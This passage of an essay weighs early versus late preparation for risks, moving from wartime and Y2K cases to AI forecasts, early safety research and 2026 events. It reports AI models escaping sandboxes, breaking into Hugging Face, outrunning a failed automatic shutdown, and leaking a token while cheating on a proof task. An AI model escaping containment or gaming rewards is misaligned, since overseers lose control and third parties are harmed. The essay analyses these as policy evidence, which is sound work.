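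The early start also affected the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to begin a Soviet programme. Spies at Los Alamos then supplied so much detail that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of an American one. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually anyway. But while racing against Germany, which had dropped out, the Allies gave the Soviets a reason to start and much of what they needed to catch up.

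The Allies had cheaper ways to reduce the German threat than building a bomb. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos sabotaged the plant that made heavy water for the German reactor experiments. If the Allies had spent more on intelligence early, they might also have learned sooner that Germany was not racing to build a bomb, though nobody could count on that in wartime. If they had known this in 1942, building a bomb for deterrence alone would not have been worthwhile.

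### Choosing the cases and knowing the endings

Each case supplies a counterexample to the claim that early preparation is dominant: the checks on harmless machines, the switch to SIKE, and the deterrent against a bomb that Germany wasn't building. We can't tell from these cases how often early preparation is worthwhile, because they are not a random sample, and other examples would give a different impression. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a paralysing illness. COVID-19, Brogan's main example, makes early preparation look wise.

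Knowing how a case ended also makes it hard to judge the decision fairly. Frisch and Peierls were wrong about the amount of uranium and had no evidence of a German project, but a sensible government with their memorandum in 1940 would still have paid for the next stage of research. The officials who checked microwave ovens in 1999 correctly expected nothing to go wrong afterwards, but their decision was much harder to justify because a year of reassuring evidence was already available.

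## What waiting and early work have yielded in AI, 2014 to 2026

Hindsight is less of a problem with AI because nobody knows yet how it will turn out. But people have been forecasting advanced AI and preparing for it long enough to check how much they learned as the years passed and how much of the early work is still useful.

### How the forecasts moved

In his 2014 essay on the timing of safety work, Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate was a 50% chance that AI would reach roughly human level by 2040. Among the top researchers in the group, the median date was 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, collects the later forecasts.

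| Who made the forecast, and when | Even chance by | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 174 experts, 2014 | 2040 | 26 |
| Metaculus, 2020 | about 2070 | 50 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | about 2033 | 7 |

Someone who followed only the expert surveys would have learned little by waiting. Experts expected human-level AI in 26 years when surveyed in 2014, and in 24 years when surveyed nine years later. Sarma and colleagues mention limited data suggesting that forecasters may be biased towards putting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The definitions also changed between surveys, from roughly human-level AI to the harder target of machines that outperform people at every task. The wording of the question greatly affects the forecast. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was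 2116, 69 years later than the date in the table.

The Metaculus forecast moved much further, although its definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. In 2020, a government that wanted to finish a ten-year preparation by the Metaculus date could have waited until 2060 to begin. Under the early 2026 forecast, it would have had to begin in 2023. The government would have learned something important by waiting, but too late to finish the preparation in time.

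Forecasts can also be too early. The AI boom of the 1980s faded, and anyone who began preparing for human-level AI then would have waited decades for the work to become useful.

### Whether waiting settled the disagreement

Experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, even though the median forecasts have moved substantially, also by decades. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described credible positions that put AGI anywhere from the late 2020s to the 2050s or later. People with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reached very different conclusions. In one forecasting tournament, skilled forecasters and AI specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks after months of structured discussion.

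In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI described using 10,000 agents to solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The disagreement ended about 14 years before the deadline, but only because AI had already solved a problem, so anyone waiting for the experts to agree got no advance notice.

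More regular measurements give some advance warning. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025 this *time horizon* doubled about every seven months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and about 10-fold at the second.

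People who react to each new reading of a measure can be misled, even if the measure is good. When the best model measured had a horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and probably fall between 15 and 40. After a model released a few months later reached about 12 hours, she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

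Sarma and colleagues suggest using such measurements as triggers. For example, planners would revise their assumptions about long timelines once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If that means two working weeks, or 80 hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon would need to improve about threefold. That would take about six months at the November rate and eleven months at the old one. A government could do useful things in that time but could hardly pass a law and staff a new agency.

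The trigger also covers only tasks that a computer can score, while much of AI research depends on judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best models were borderline by METR's standard, whereas a year earlier they had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

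### Evidence from inside a company

The best evidence about how fast AI is improving itself comes from inside the companies that build it. METR had unusually good access to one of them for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. On the central estimate, progress that used to take two years would take one year, and the uncertainty range implies 8 to 18 months.

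METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version also omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could have helped other AI developers. A government that waits for public proof may therefore never see the best evidence.

The assessment did change some minds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to think it much more likely that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow. He breaks the possible feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The report convinced him that the first step was much stronger than he had thought, meaning that AI's contribution to research labour was larger.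 For the second step, a doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain from extra labour, but the shortage could still take effect later. By waiting, he had learned a good deal about when AI might automate research, but much less about what would happen next.

Ord expected the uncertainty to last until the changes had begun, and so far that has held up fairly well. This is a reason to start early on preparations that take a long time, but not on everything. Sarma and colleagues would base workforce policies on changes already visible in the labour market, and security measures on what AI can do. A retraining scheme designed around the jobs AI has actually replaced may well be better than one designed around a forecast.

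Much of what people learned also came from building larger models. Outsiders could learn by waiting only because companies were learning by doing.

### Which early research kept its value

Ord guessed in 2014 that research on specific dangers might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Few people working on AI safety then were planning for large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and now dominate the field. Some of the safety research from that time has remained much more useful than the rest.

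The most widely used result of early work was probably a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A computer learned to predict their answers, and the robot trained on those predictions. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it to do a backflip. Five years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT. The method carried over easily to text because people can compare two pieces of writing just as they can compare two clips.

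But an AI system that does what people want is also easier to sell, so RLHF may have brought more capable systems closer. Christiano addressed this objection in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that without RLHF people would have underestimated what AI could do for longer, and progress would then have come later but more abruptly. If he is right, the early work improved the technology and also gave people better warning of what it could do, but if his critics are right, preparing for the technology made it more likely to arrive.

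Some early work described problems that are still unsolved. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own vision. Ten years later, an OpenAI model publicly exposed a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The 2016 description fits this behaviour well.

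Other work has been less useful so far. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to stop an AI system from learning to avoid being switched off. When OpenAI needed to stop a training run in September 2026, the problem was more ordinary: the automatic shutdown didn't work. The research may still matter for later systems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had the most ambitious programme. In 2014 it set out to develop a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, hoping that people could build a safe system on it. Companies have since trained language models without such a theory. In 2017 MIRI also began a separate line of research that it kept mostly private. Its director, Nate Soares, judged in 2020 that this effort had "largely failed", and MIRI later gave priority to policy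 and public communication. One of its ideas that did spread is *corrigibility*, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down.

In these cases, work remained most useful when it didn't assume much about how future AI would be built. But these are famous cases, and nobody has estimated the value of all the research from the period. They can't refute Ord's guess about an average project, because most early research could have been nearly worthless even though RLHF was not. Still, a single success may make up for many failures. If one early project in a hundred was worth 200 later ones and the others were worth nothing, early research was worth twice as much on average as later research.

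### Research or growth?

In January 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord had also posted his essay, polled its readers on his advice. The poll asked whether the movement should have put more into growing its community and less into research over the previous decade.

One commenter leaned towards yes, writing that the movement had been a marked success but still lacked the talent and influence that big problems demand, and that it had repeatedly drawn people and money away from activities that were helping it grow. Another recommended learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to leave well-paid jobs for more useful ones. A third based her answer on the view that people who expect dangerous AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. These are the opinions of a handful of people, and none of them estimated what extra growth would have achieved.

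A reader of the original essay had already objected in 2014 that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while only talking about it attracts people who like to talk. If so, spending less on research might also have slowed growth.

Building up resources early also carries risk. Money remains useful when the danger changes form, but the collapse of FTX showed that a movement can lose much of its money within weeks.

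### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The events of 2026 suggest what a late response can achieve. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, gave the incident as one reason for slowing down. The other was preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

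OpenAI first published those rules in December 2023. This early preparation was useful in August 2026, because it supplied a threshold that the company had set before it had a model that might reach it. But the rules were out of date within three years. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting them.

The August measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot. But the automatic shutdown failed, so the run went on for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

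OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards the company now uses. OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access and has its strongest models keep looking for ways out. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before release.

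More lead time would have helped with the central stop. Building one requires no knowledge of what future AI will be like, and OpenAI could have tested it on weaker models. Lead time would have helped less with the gap in isolation that the model found, because OpenAI learned of that gap only when the model used it. Engineers who had started on isolation two years earlier would probably have left some other gap.

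OpenAI could respond late partly because these repairs took only days or weeks and the escapes appear to have done little lasting damage. A more capable or more destructive model could do a great deal in two and a half hours. The 35-second limit also applies only after a person or an automatic system has noticed the problem and ordered a stop.

Some other preparations are much slower. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a *safety case*, the kind of structured argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI still described this as an aspiration for AI. An earlier start would have given people time to work out what such a case should contain, though they would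 have had to revise it as models became more capable.

Agreement between companies may be slower still. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about coordinating a pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies may find it hard to agree. TechSpot adds that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A company can stop its own training in a day, but changing the law so that competitors may stop together could take years. A government could have begun that work long before anyone needed a pause.

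### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, but that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting them. Defenders who had planned by that trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than they expected.

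The head start was short because on 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix. If maintainers made all the recorded repairs in the seven months after April, they fixed about 31 a month, and at that rate the rest would take 13 years. The actual time may be much shorter, because the ledger may omit some fixes and maintainers can also use AI to work faster.

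A few more months of early access would therefore have made the list longer without reducing the repair backlog much. Earlier spending on the people who maintain widely used software would probably have helped more. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. It listed underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted for decades. Paying for maintenance is close to a no-regret measure, since ordinary criminals exploit the same kinds of flaws.

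Finding flaws in old software may have been worth leaving until later. A company that had paid experts to search all its old software in 2016 would have spent far more than one that waited for AI to do it. Automatic tools similarly made part of the work on the year 2000 bug much cheaper. But the company that waited still needed staff who could test and install the repairs, and hiring and training them takes time.

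### Without a second history

The effects of the early safety work can't be measured, because there is no comparison case without it. Without that work, other people might have invented RLHF a year or two later, or companies might have released language models that were much harder to control. Some of the people who prepared for AI also later built it. Amodei, who co-wrote both the 2016 list of problems and the 2017 paper on human preferences, now runs Anthropic. His early work may have made AI safer, sped up its development, or both.

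The outcome is also still unknown. By December 2026, AI agents had broken into several computer systems with apparently little lasting harm. This could mean that the danger is small, that the safeguards are working, or that today's models cannot yet do much worse. Even if transformative AI arrives in 2033 and goes well, people may argue about the preparations, as Quiggin and Thomas still argue about the year 2000 bug.
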